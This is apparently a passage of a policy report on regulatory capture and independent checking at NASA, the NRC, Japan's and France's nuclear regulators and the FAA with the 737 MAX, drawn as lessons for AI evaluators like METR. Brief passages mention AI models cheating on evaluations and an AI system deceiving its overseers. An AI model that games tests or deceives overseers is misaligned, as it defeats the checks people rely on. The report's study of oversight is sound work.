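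By 2014 the main problem was money. The NASA Office of Inspector General was satisfied with how NASA selected projects, but NASA could pay for IV&V on only 13 of the 17 projects it had identified for the 2014 financial year. The president's budget would have covered nine, and Congress added enough for four more. The remaining projects had to accept the risk or reduce it in some other way.

Money that could have paid for checks was also going to the building in Fairmont. NASA spent $37.5 million on the programme in 2013, including $12.3 million for facilities and administration. Over 20 years it had paid the university's corporation $82.8 million in running costs, including $993,000 for a new roof on a building NASA did not own. The auditors estimated that moving staff out could save up to $9.7 million over four years. NASA agreed to look for a cheaper arrangement.

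The auditors also described one satellite that went without IV&V. In 2009 NASA identified the software of TDRS-K, a communications relay, as a candidate but lacked the funds to check it. The project arranged its own extra testing by people who had not developed the software but were not independent of the project's managers or budget. After launch, interference from a gyroscope, which senses the spacecraft's orientation, caused trouble reaching the proper orbit, and controllers had to send up a software fix.

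The IV&V programme had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function and could have examined the software that controlled the gyroscope, though the auditors did not claim that it would have found the fault. The case shows that testers with some technical independence can miss a problem, and that NASA sometimes went without stronger checks on software it had already judged risky. The project also had not recorded the fault in its risk database, so other teams could not easily learn from it.

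NASA's 2014 presentation gives a more flattering account, crediting IV&V with finding more than 100 problems in the top two severity classes over 22 years of shuttle work. On the Mars Science Laboratory mission, which landed the Curiosity rover, IV&V raised 952 issues in six and a half years, 81 of them in the top two classes. Projects accepted more than 90% of the issues IV&V raised.

A project can accept that an issue is real without changing its software, so this acceptance rate can be consistent with the 6 recommendations out of 219. The programme was also describing its own success, and the presentation does not show how many of the faults the developers would have found themselves. The shuttle findings of 1992 are better evidence because an outside committee reported that the developers had missed some of the errors. These findings support the view that IV&V worked where NASA applied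 it, but they do not show how many missions it saved.

### Budget and staff in 2025–26

NASA's overhead budget shielded the checkers from project managers, but not from the White House. In NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025), the agency planned to "significantly reduce and restructure" the IV&V programme. The Dominion Post's *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* (2025) reported how the money would change, in millions of dollars:

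| Budget account | 2024 | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, Security and Mission Services | 39.2 | 9.9 |
| Exploration | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Space Operations | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Science | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 43.3 | 13.8 |

The cut would have taken away two-thirds of the programme's money. The programme would also have relied more on the parts of NASA that run missions, whose share of its funding would have risen from about a tenth to more than a quarter. Even before the cut, the programme cost less than 0.2% of NASA's budget.

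West Virginia's politicians objected. Senator Shelley Moore Capito's office told The Dominion Post that she would oppose any cut that affected the facility's workforce or mission. Putting the facility in Fairmont had left the programme with an expensive building, but had also given it defenders in Congress.

Congress did not accept the wider cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* (2026) put the account that provides most of IV&V's funding at about $3.0 billion for 2026, against a request of $2.1 billion. It gave no separate figure for IV&V. According to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request*, NASA had not released its detailed spending plan by 20 April, so it is unclear how much IV&V received. The White House has since asked Congress to cut NASA's total budget by 23% for 2027.

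The facility was still open in March 2026, when the head of NASA toured it (Office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito, *Capito Visits NASA IV&V Facility with NASA Administrator*, 2026). Its current staffing is harder to establish. In May 2014 the programme had 273 people, of whom 224 were contractors and 44 were civil servants. GAO's *NASA*, an assessment of the agency's major projects, reported that NASA as a whole lost 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22% of the total, and announced in February 2026 that it would start hiring again. If contractors still do most of the IV&V work, the programme's capacity depends more on the budget than on those job cuts.

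### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

At NASA, the checkers and the customer belong to the same agency. NASA owns the spacecraft and suffers the loss if the software fails, so it has a strong reason to want to know about problems early. Its leaders can overrule a project manager, and they can require suppliers by contract to give the checkers access, as they eventually did with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. METR and Anthropic have no common superior who could do this. Even with these advantages, it took two National Research Council reviews, the GAO and a congressional committee to stop NASA's shuttle office from dropping its checkers.

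NASA's checkers also had much more time than AI evaluators, who usually get days or weeks with a model before its release. Each update to the shuttle's software took about 28 months to develop, approve and put into use, and Intermetrics could follow it from the beginning.

The most important difference is that NASA's checkers can compare the code with written requirements. This protection is incomplete because the requirements may be wrong. The Endeavour error came from faulty requirements, and the National Research Council found that the shuttle developers generally did not check during inspections whether the requirements suited the hardware and other systems on which the software ran.

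Nobody writes a comparable specification for everything a language model may do. Its behaviour emerges from training, and evaluators have to look for dangerous abilities that its developer may not have anticipated. They can follow NASA's method more closely when they audit the developer itself, because they can compare its written claims with its records, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey.

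## How do nuclear regulators keep experts of their own, and when has that failed?

Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought promotion was getting in the way of regulation, and Congress broke up the agency with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection. Reactor development went to a separate agency, and a few years later to the Department of Energy.

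The NRC's position is more like an AI evaluator's than that of NASA's software checkers was, because power companies own the reactors it inspects and employ the people who know them best. But the NRC, unlike METR and other private evaluators, has the legal power to demand information, station inspectors at a plant, fine the owner and order a reactor to shut down.

Congress also wrote some of the agency's technical offices into the Act. One is the office that oversees reactors, whose director the commissioners appoint, according to a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026). Another is a research office. Other parts of the agency grow and shrink with the workload. In 2006, as applications for new reactors increased, the NRC created a separate office to handle them, then merged it back when cheap natural gas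 and a changed economy altered the market.

### Inspectors, laboratories and computer codes

The NRC says some of its inspectors used to work in the nuclear industry, while others came from the US Navy's reactor programme or straight from university. The Navy is a valuable source of inspectors because its people learn to run reactors without working for a power company.

The NRC tests all candidates for inspector posts at a plant, whatever their background. Its *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) requires them to take set courses, complete a site-readiness assessment and appear before an assessment board. At least three board members judge how well a candidate can apply the training to likely situations. After qualifying, inspectors take a refresher course every three years on the type of reactor they oversee.

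The NRC's research office handles harder technical questions and pays the Department of Energy's national laboratories to do much of the work. The laboratories employ reactor specialists whose wages do not come from power companies. However, the laboratories are not entirely neutral, because the department that owns them also promotes nuclear energy.

The agency and the laboratories have also built programs that simulate reactors, so that the NRC can check an operator's calculations. For example, an operator has to show that if a large pipe broke and the reactor started losing its cooling water, the emergency cooling would keep the fuel below a temperature limit. The operator usually does this with a program from the company that designed the reactor. NRC staff can simulate the same accident with TRACE, their own program for the flow of water and steam. For accidents in which the fuel melts,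 they have MELCOR, which Sandia National Laboratories develops for them. If their results differ from the operator's by more than they expect, they ask the operator to explain.

A second code can expose a mistake in the first unless both rely on the same bad data or faulty assumption, but it cannot help with an accident that nobody has thought to simulate.

### Living next to the plant

Since 1978 the NRC has also kept its own resident inspectors at the plants. There are about 150 of them, with at least two for each plant. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check the plant's records to see whether it has fixed known faults. Employees can bring safety worries to them directly.

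Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, so they could easily become friends with the people they inspect. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and makes them disclose any existing relationships. The NRC (2026) also requires inspectors to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity". No resident inspector may stay at one plant for more than seven years.

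The NRC has had trouble deciding how long a resident inspector should stay at one plant. In the early 1980s it made inspectors move at least every five years. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) accepted that moving gave inspectors wider experience and so helped their objectivity. But moving house could cost them money, and GAO feared that experienced inspectors would resign. It recommended that the NRC encourage moves rather than require them and find other ways to assess objectivity, and the NRC revised its policy. The question was still open in the 1990s, when the commissioners asked for a paper on balancing objectivity with continuity of expertise (NRC, 1997).

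Any limit on how long an inspector can stay at one plant means losing some knowledge of that plant. The NRC tries to keep part of it by having the old and new inspectors overlap for about three months.

### Fees without a choice of inspector

Industry fees supplied about $546 million of the NRC's $626 million budget in the 2004 financial year, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

Nuclear operators pay fees to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) but do not control its funding. Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, and the NRC then bills the companies it regulates. It charges them for specific services, such as reviewing an application or carrying out an inspection, and spreads the remaining costs over licence holders as an annual fee. A company that dislikes its inspectors still has to pay and cannot hire different ones. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which Kwak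 described as courting savings banks with lax regulation, was in a weaker position because a bank could change its charter and take its fees to another regulator.

Fees still give the industry a reason to want less inspection, since more hours mean larger bills. But companies cannot threaten to take their business elsewhere, so they have to press for less inspection through Congress, the White House or the commissioners.

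### What the NRC missed at Davis-Besse

All these arrangements were in place at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. On 7 March 2002, while the reactor was shut down, its owner FirstEnergy found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes in the lid and eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the back-up systems had also failed, the fuel would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

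The NRC had enough experts overall. It had about 2,900 employees at the time of GAO's review, and it had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts. In 1987, two other plants found serious corrosion on their reactor vessel lids.

The signs at Davis-Besse had been building up for several years, as GAO described in 2004:

- Unexplained leakage from the cooling system rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. It stayed at two to four times the old level after FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve.
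- Boric acid collected on the air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before. Workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times. Some of the deposits contained rust.
- In 2000 a FirstEnergy official, by his own account, showed a resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid itself.

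The inspector did not remember the photographs. He told GAO that he would not have thought them significant anyway, because he did not know what rust and boric acid on the lid might mean. The resident inspectors knew about most of the other signs, but they thought FirstEnergy understood the causes and was dealing with them. Some officials at the NRC's regional office had also heard of the signs, but the office did not report them to headquarters, and no technical specialist who might have seen the danger learned of them. A regional inspector who oversaw work on the lid in 2000 had not heard of the agency's own warnings about boric acid.

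A staff shortage in the region was part of the trouble. The post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of a year from June 1997, and again from September 1999 to May 2000. Inspectors also had to spend time on other plants there that had more obvious problems.

The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which meant fewer inspections and fewer questions at the plant. In 2000 the agency adopted a new system that kept minor matters out of inspection reports. The leak was below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, so the reports no longer mentioned it. Inspectors compared each reading with the limit and gave too little weight to the fact that leakage had at least doubled.

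FirstEnergy's records made the fault harder to find. Work orders indicated that the company had cleaned the lid in 2000, but it had not finished the job. The NRC objected that GAO had paid too little attention to how heavily the agency must rely on companies for complete and accurate information. Any regulator of a large plant must rely on companies in this way, which is a reason to have inspectors who know when to doubt the records.

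### The delayed shutdown

The NRC did know about the risk of cracked tubes. In spring 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several of its tubes, which could make a tube snap off. In August, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until 31 March, when it was due to refuel.

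NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the reactor. The agency had issued only one such order to a working power plant before, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It did not issue this one, and instead agreed with FirstEnergy that the reactor would shut down by 16 February.

The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reported in December 2002 that this decision was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. According to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*, FirstEnergy had told the agency that an early shutdown could be costly and might cause power shortages in Ohio. The Inspector General linked the concern about cost to an NRC performance goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated. He also thought the agency had begun to demand absolute proof of danger before closing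 a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance that the public was safe should have been enough.

The commissioners rejected the finding about cost. Their chairman replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that expert staff had unanimously agreed the plant could run safely until February. He added that the August notice had allowed for a later date, that the cracks turned out to be of the size and type the staff had predicted, and that nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion. He conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the extra precautions FirstEnergy had promised.

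Meserve had a point about hindsight, since it is unfair to judge a decision about cracks by corrosion the staff had not discovered. The unanimous agreement also counts against the view of NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, that the agency simply overruled its own experts.

But the technical case for waiting was poor. GAO asked three academic specialists to review it, and they found that the staff had underestimated the risk and had not calculated how uncertain their estimate was. Even this low estimate was above the level the NRC normally accepted. The staff had used guidance meant for changes to operating licences, and the agency did not explain its decision in writing for more than a year.

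NRC staff had also relied on false information. In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, FirstEnergy paid $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while trying to postpone the shutdown.

Carpenter and Moss would want proof that FirstEnergy had turned the NRC away from the public interest. The company tried to, and it got most of the delay it wanted. It is harder to say how much of that delay the company caused, because the NRC had already committed to sparing companies unnecessary expense.

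The NRC afterwards required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid damage. According to *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004), a senior official accepted that the agency's oversight during the 2000 refuelling had been an institutional failure. But the NRC rejected two of GAO's recommendations. It said it already had enough guidance on when to close a plant, and that looking for early signs of declining safety in how a company was run would amount to managing the company.

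### Japan before Fukushima

From 2001, Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. Many of NISA's officials were career civil servants who changed posts every two or three years, sometimes to one unrelated to reactors. The engineers they dealt with had often spent their whole careers at a utility. A separate public body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, employed technical specialists to support NISA, but the officials who made decisions did not work there.

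On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out the power that cooled its reactors. Three of them melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission with the right to demand documents. The commission interviewed 1,167 people and published its findings in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012).

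The commission called the accident "manmade". It found that since 2006 both NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions but gave it no specific instructions to take any. TEPCO had also made none of the earthquake reinforcements needed on the three oldest reactors. NISA had let TEPCO decide when to do the work, and tacitly accepted a long delay.

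In one case, the regulators depended on the companies to justify the regulators' own decision. They told the operators that preparing for a station blackout, the loss of all power at a plant, was unnecessary because a blackout was unlikely and other safeguards existed. They then asked the operators to write a report explaining why. The commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this, after NISA had ignored several requests.

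Regulators also made little use of knowledge from abroad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to take extra precautions against the loss of large parts of a site. The commission thought the accident might have been prevented if NISA had passed these measures on to TEPCO and TEPCO had adopted them.

According to the commission, the regulators' "lack of expertise resulted in 'regulatory capture'". It blamed much of the pressure on the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' lobbying group. TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it opposed them through the federation and drew out the negotiations. The regulators had their own reason to give way, because they had assured the public for years that nuclear power was safe and stricter rules would have suggested otherwise.

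### Was it capture?

In the same report, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, instead blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a "reluctance to question authority". He thought that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. Scientific American called his note "curiously abstract". If culture was the cause, it is hard to say what anyone at TEPCO or NISA should have done differently. Culture also does not explain why the Onagawa plant, which another Japanese utility had built on higher ground, safely withstood the same tsunami.

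*Lessons From Fukushima* recounts that Prime Minister Naoto Kan appointed Yotaro Hatamura, a specialist in how accidents happen, to chair the government's own inquiry. That inquiry gave less attention to collusion and more to a "safety myth", a belief among both officials and companies that a severe accident would not happen in Japan. People who hold such a belief will neglect precautions even if nobody lobbies them.

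Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown* suggests separating three kinds of regulatory failure: too few resources, poor management or expertise, and capture. They often occur together but need different remedies. For example, better training would help officials who cannot follow an engineer's argument, but would do little for those who understand it and have reasons not to act on it.

Both problems existed in Japan. TEPCO's campaign against new rules meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test, because the commission documented both the company's motives and the rules that were never adopted. But the word "capture" fits less well, because it suggests that an industry took over a once-independent regulator, and NISA's parent ministry had wanted nuclear power to expand from the start. The commission also described TEPCO as both obeying the ministry and manipulating it.

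### Japan's new regulator

In September 2012 Japan abolished NISA and gave its work to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority. Five commissioners lead the authority, which is under the environment ministry instead of the economy ministry. In 2014 it absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, so the specialists now work in the same body as the officials who make the decisions.

The law also bars staff who join the authority's secretariat from going back to a ministry department that promotes nuclear power, although there were exceptions for the first five years. The rule was meant to stop officials from treating safety regulation as a temporary post in a career at the economy ministry, where a strict decision might count against them later.

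A new law quickly made Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority independent, but its expertise took longer to build. A team from the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the authority in January 2016 and found that it was independent and transparent but needed stronger technical competence and a better inspection system. Japan then changed the law to give inspectors freer access to plants, and the new system began in 2020.

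The authority has since used its independence against a power company. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because the reactor's owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it. This was the first restart the authority had refused under the post-Fukushima rules.

The no-return rule does not fully separate the authority from the economy ministry. It stops staff from going back to the ministry, but the authority can still recruit from there, and in 2022 a former ministry official became head of its secretariat. That year secretariat staff met ministry officials privately to discuss letting reactors run for longer, before the commissioners had discussed it in public. In 2023 the commissioners approved the change by four votes to one, and parliament moved the limit on a reactor's working life into a law that the economy ministry administers.

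A private panel, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), reviewed the reforms after ten years and worried instead about a "homework style" of regulation, in which officials set requirements for every danger they can anticipate and companies treat meeting them as the goal. Even if the rules are the strictest in the world, as people in Japan like to say, companies that meet every requirement may stop looking for dangers the rules don't cover, and the public may again believe that the plants are completely safe.

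### France puts its experts and its regulator together

France used to separate its technical experts from the officials who made decisions. The Nuclear Safety Authority licensed and inspected plants, while a public institute called IRSN studied the technical questions. The institute published its opinions, so outsiders could see when the authority decided against its advice.

On 1 January 2025 the two merged into a single Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection, with about 2,000 staff. The government was planning new reactors and wanted quicker decisions. Parliament had rejected the merger in 2023, after protests by the institute's staff, but approved it in 2024.

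Supporters of the merger could point to the NRC, which has long had its own researchers. Opponents feared that experts would soften their advice once they shared an employer with the people who had to act on it. The law is meant to prevent this by separating the people who write an expert opinion from those who make the decision, and by requiring the new authority to publish technical opinions.

Japan merged its two bodies because its regulator knew too little. The French authority already had good advice, so it had less to gain from its own merger. It also lost an institute that could contradict it in public.

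### Pressure on the NRC since 2025

American policy has turned against the NRC's caution. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the agency to work more efficiently. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. E&E News' *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* reported that the order called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, set deadlines for reviewing reactors and told the agency to reorganise. According to the NRC, the order also directed it to revise its inspection and security rules to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The Inspector General had criticised a similar goal at Davis-Besse.

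In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said that he had been given no cause.

The NRC was also losing staff. All employees, even those in critical posts, could accept the government's offer of paid leave followed by resignation, according to the NRC's *August Senate EPW Request*. Another 184 had retired or left between 20 January and the end of July. At a briefing that year, the NRC said it expected to lose 291 people in the 2025 financial year, nearly 11% of its workforce. A hiring freeze was in force, and the agency had hired only 105 people.

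GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, reported that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, most of whom retired voluntarily. The ADVANCE Act had let the NRC hire people directly and pay them more, but by July 2026 it had used neither power. It had spent $335,000 on performance bonuses for 18 people. Officials said they first needed to finish a computer tool for working out which staff the agency needed, and they had already postponed it several times. In a separate review, GAO (2026) found that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations GAO had marked as priorities in May 2025.

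In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for changes that, together with earlier ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* defends the cuts by saying that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections take a lot of work and find very little. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. In early April, according to the NRC, the commissioners approved plans to roughly halve the effort spent on security inspections. They also decided that power companies will lead the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, while NRC staff watch. The agency will stop running these drills itself by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

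Dropping inspections that never find anything is reasonable, but the NRC also expects its changes to produce fewer written findings of very low safety significance and to reduce the burden on companies with good records. FirstEnergy had a good record, and the leak at Davis-Besse looked minor. If trivial findings go unrecorded, a specialist elsewhere in the agency is less likely to notice that several of them are related.

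The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, a former resident inspector, supports the changes. According to Power Magazine, he called the executive order "the catalyst" for a year in which the agency approved the first commercial advanced reactor in decades and renewed 18 operating licences. One renewal took less than 12 months, a record for its type.

Faster decisions do not show whether the agency examined the plants as well as before. The agency's own watchdog, the NRC Office of the Inspector General, puts this problem first in *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), where it describes the challenge as reforming regulation "while Ensuring Regulatory Integrity".

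Members of Congress have asked for details. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, they counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under simultaneous revision, and doubted that the NRC had assessed their combined effect on safety. The NRC is also bringing its reactor inspectors together under a chief inspector and moving technical training into the research office, according to its *Changes Ahead*. A chief inspector could help to prevent a repeat of the problem at Davis-Besse, where information stayed in one region, if enough experienced people remain to interpret the information.

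Power companies had wanted lighter regulation for years, but the orders came from the president and Congress. An agency with expert staff and mandatory industry fees can still lose much of its capacity within two years if the government's priorities change.

### What carries over to AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that regulators without enough expertise were more likely to be captured, because the industry would know far more than they did. Japan's nuclear regulation before Fukushima supports this. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had people who understood boric acid, but they did not see the evidence, which suggests that hiring experts is only part of the answer. Evaluators stationed inside an AI company, as METR's now are at Anthropic, could have the same problem if confidentiality terms keep them from showing something odd to an outside specialist.

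The NRC's specialists have had decades to learn about reactors, which change slowly. Many of the reactors operating in 2004 had been running since the early or mid-1970s. Anthropic, by contrast, went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 between February and September 2026. A refresher course every three years would be useless at that pace. An AI evaluator's tools also become outdated faster than a nuclear regulator's, because tests of AI models soon become too easy, while the physics in TRACE stays the same from one reactor to the next. An evaluator that wants its own tools therefore needs a steady income to keep paying for new ones.

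Standards are a bigger difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic about borrowing from the nuclear industry. For example, they borrow the idea of "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to show that its risks are below a set level. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pipe will break, though GAO's consultants thought the Davis-Besse estimate was so uncertain that its value was doubtful. Nobody has comparable failure statistics for an AI system that deceives its overseers.

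*From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes that, without settled standards, regulators set broad principles and leave developers to work out adequate safety practices. Because much of the expertise is in private companies, regulators would learn from developers while building their own expertise. The paper acknowledges the risk of capture. Early on, this arrangement would look uncomfortably like NISA asking the utilities to explain why they need not prepare for a blackout. The regulator would need enough staff of its own from the start to reject a developer's explanation, and a legal right to the records behind it.

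AI evaluators can keep a record of small anomalies from one model to the next and investigate when the pattern changes, even if every result is still below the developer's threshold. Davis-Besse lacked this practice, and evaluators can adopt it before anyone agrees on standards. METR did something like this when it compared how often Opus 4.6 and its predecessor had cheated.

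## What happened when aviation regulators relied on the manufacturer's own engineers?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends its own inspectors to live near power plants. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, relies much more on manufacturers' own engineers. It authorises them to judge, on the government's behalf, whether their employer's aircraft meet the safety rules.

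Airlines cannot fly a new model until the FAA has certified it. A *type certificate* approves the design, and a *production certificate* allows the manufacturer to build it. Each finished aircraft also needs an *airworthiness certificate*, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets the regulations, and the FAA has to find that it does. This usually takes five to eight years, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The Transportation Secretary appointed the committee to review the FAA's aircraft certification process after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

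A company that changes an existing design can apply to amend the old type certificate. The FAA then examines the changes and whatever they affect, but not the rest of the aircraft. Boeing took this route with the 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

### Working for the manufacturer and the FAA at once

Congress has allowed aviation regulators to delegate some of their work since the 1920s. For a long time the FAA delegated engineering questions to designated engineering representatives, or DERs. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation, the FAA appointed DERs individually and limited what each could approve. Within those limits, a DER could examine engineering data, carry out inspections and tests, and find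 that part of a design complied with the regulations, but the FAA still issued the certificate.

Some designated engineering representatives (DERs) were consultants who could work for any client. Others worked for a manufacturer and checked its products. Company DERs usually knew the aircraft better than consultants did, but they also had more to lose by annoying a manager, who could affect their pay and promotion. Consultants could look for other clients, although they might not find many if they had a reputation for being difficult.

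A company DER therefore had two supervisors. The employer managed the engineer's ordinary job, and a contact at the FAA oversaw the delegated work. The FAA could end the appointment, but it rarely did, and the process was slow. In one case it became concerned about a DER in 1997 but did not drop him until January 2001, after finding that he had approved aircraft repairs without the authority to do so.

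### The case for delegation

The FAA cannot employ enough people who know every new aircraft as well as its designers do. Even a large government staff would have to learn the design from the company, and regulators in other countries delegate for the same reason. The workload is also heavy, with the FAA's certification branch issuing 4,173 certificates for modifications to existing designs and 10,340 approvals for new parts between 2013 and 2017. In principle, delegation lets the agency leave familiar, low-risk items to the manufacturer and assign its own engineers to anything new or critical to safety.

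Defenders of the system also cite aviation's safety record. The Special Committee reported that deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019, and took this as evidence that certification was effective.

This impressive record is weak evidence about delegation, because better training, technology and procedures also made flying safer. The 2019 figure also cannot include the 346 people who died in the two MAX crashes that financial year. With about a billion passengers a year, those deaths alone would have added roughly 35 per 100 million. The victims were flying with Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, so their deaths do not count against American carriers, but the FAA had certified the aircraft.

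### From DERs to the ODA

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. Under an ODA, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of employees who make the findings. Many company DERs gave up their individual appointments to join such units. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009, and by 2019 its unit had about 1,500 members.

The manufacturer had always paid these engineers, but the ODA changed who selected them and whom they talked to. The last column of the table shows what Congress changed after the crashes.

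| | Company DER | Boeing ODA member before the 2020 law | Boeing ODA member under the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | FAA appoints | Boeing appoints, with little FAA involvement | FAA must approve each member |
| Pay | Manufacturer | Boeing | Boeing |
| Contact with the FAA | Regular contact with an FAA supervisor | Mostly through Boeing managers and advisers | Direct contact with an FAA adviser |

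One reason for the change was that the FAA's specialists were getting a lot of questions from individual designees. Boeing's managers could now sort these and pass on the important ones, but this let the company decide which ones were important. In October 2019, an international team of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that ODA members could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only for help in understanding a documented way of showing compliance. The team thought this prevented members from freely raising concerns.

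A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that DERs "knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought that threat no longer existed. This is one person's recollection, and the FAA had rarely removed DERs, so the threat may have felt stronger than it was.

Signs of trouble appeared before the MAX. In 2015 Boeing settled a group of FAA enforcement cases for an initial $12 million. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee reports that the investigations found ODA members had represented Boeing's interests when they should have represented the FAA's. The settlement barred the two most senior people in the ODA programme from advocating for the company.

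### How much did Boeing certify?

Accounts of the MAX often say that Boeing certified 96% of its own work, but that figure is not specific to the MAX. Neither is a similar one from the Transportation Department's Inspector General, who reported from FAA data that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* (2022) explains that such percentages count certification plans and the items due under each plan. The share has routinely exceeded 90% for several decades, so it was already high when the FAA still relied on DERs.

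The Inspector General found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks for the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The Special Committee, which counted differently, found that the FAA had at first delegated 35 of 93 certification plans. By both counts, the FAA initially kept most of the work. The committee explained that the FAA delegated more as it became more confident in the design and in Boeing.

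These percentages do not measure risk, because a minor change to the cabin can count as much as a change to the flight controls. The regulator delegated a slightly smaller percentage of the work on the MAX to Boeing than was usual in the industry, but that work included the system that caused the crashes.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

That system was flight-control software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. Boeing added it to compensate for the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s and made the aircraft less stable in some situations. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail. It used data from only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could set it off.

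In 2013 Boeing staff worried that if they emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company but tell outsiders that the software was an addition to an existing system called speed trim. An ODA member approved this. Boeing later told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the committee pointed out that Boeing had not mentioned the decision to describe the software differently to outsiders.

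According to the international team, the FAA initially retained review of the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned the software and gave it more power to move the stabiliser. The company did not update the affected certification plans or tell the FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, which supervised its ODA. At about the same time, Boeing asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the flight manual. The group agreed without knowing about the redesign.

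The FAA's test pilots in Seattle learned of the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the agency's other offices.

Early in the programme, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. This cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. Several of Boeing's ODA members knew about the test between 2015 and 2018, but none told the FAA.

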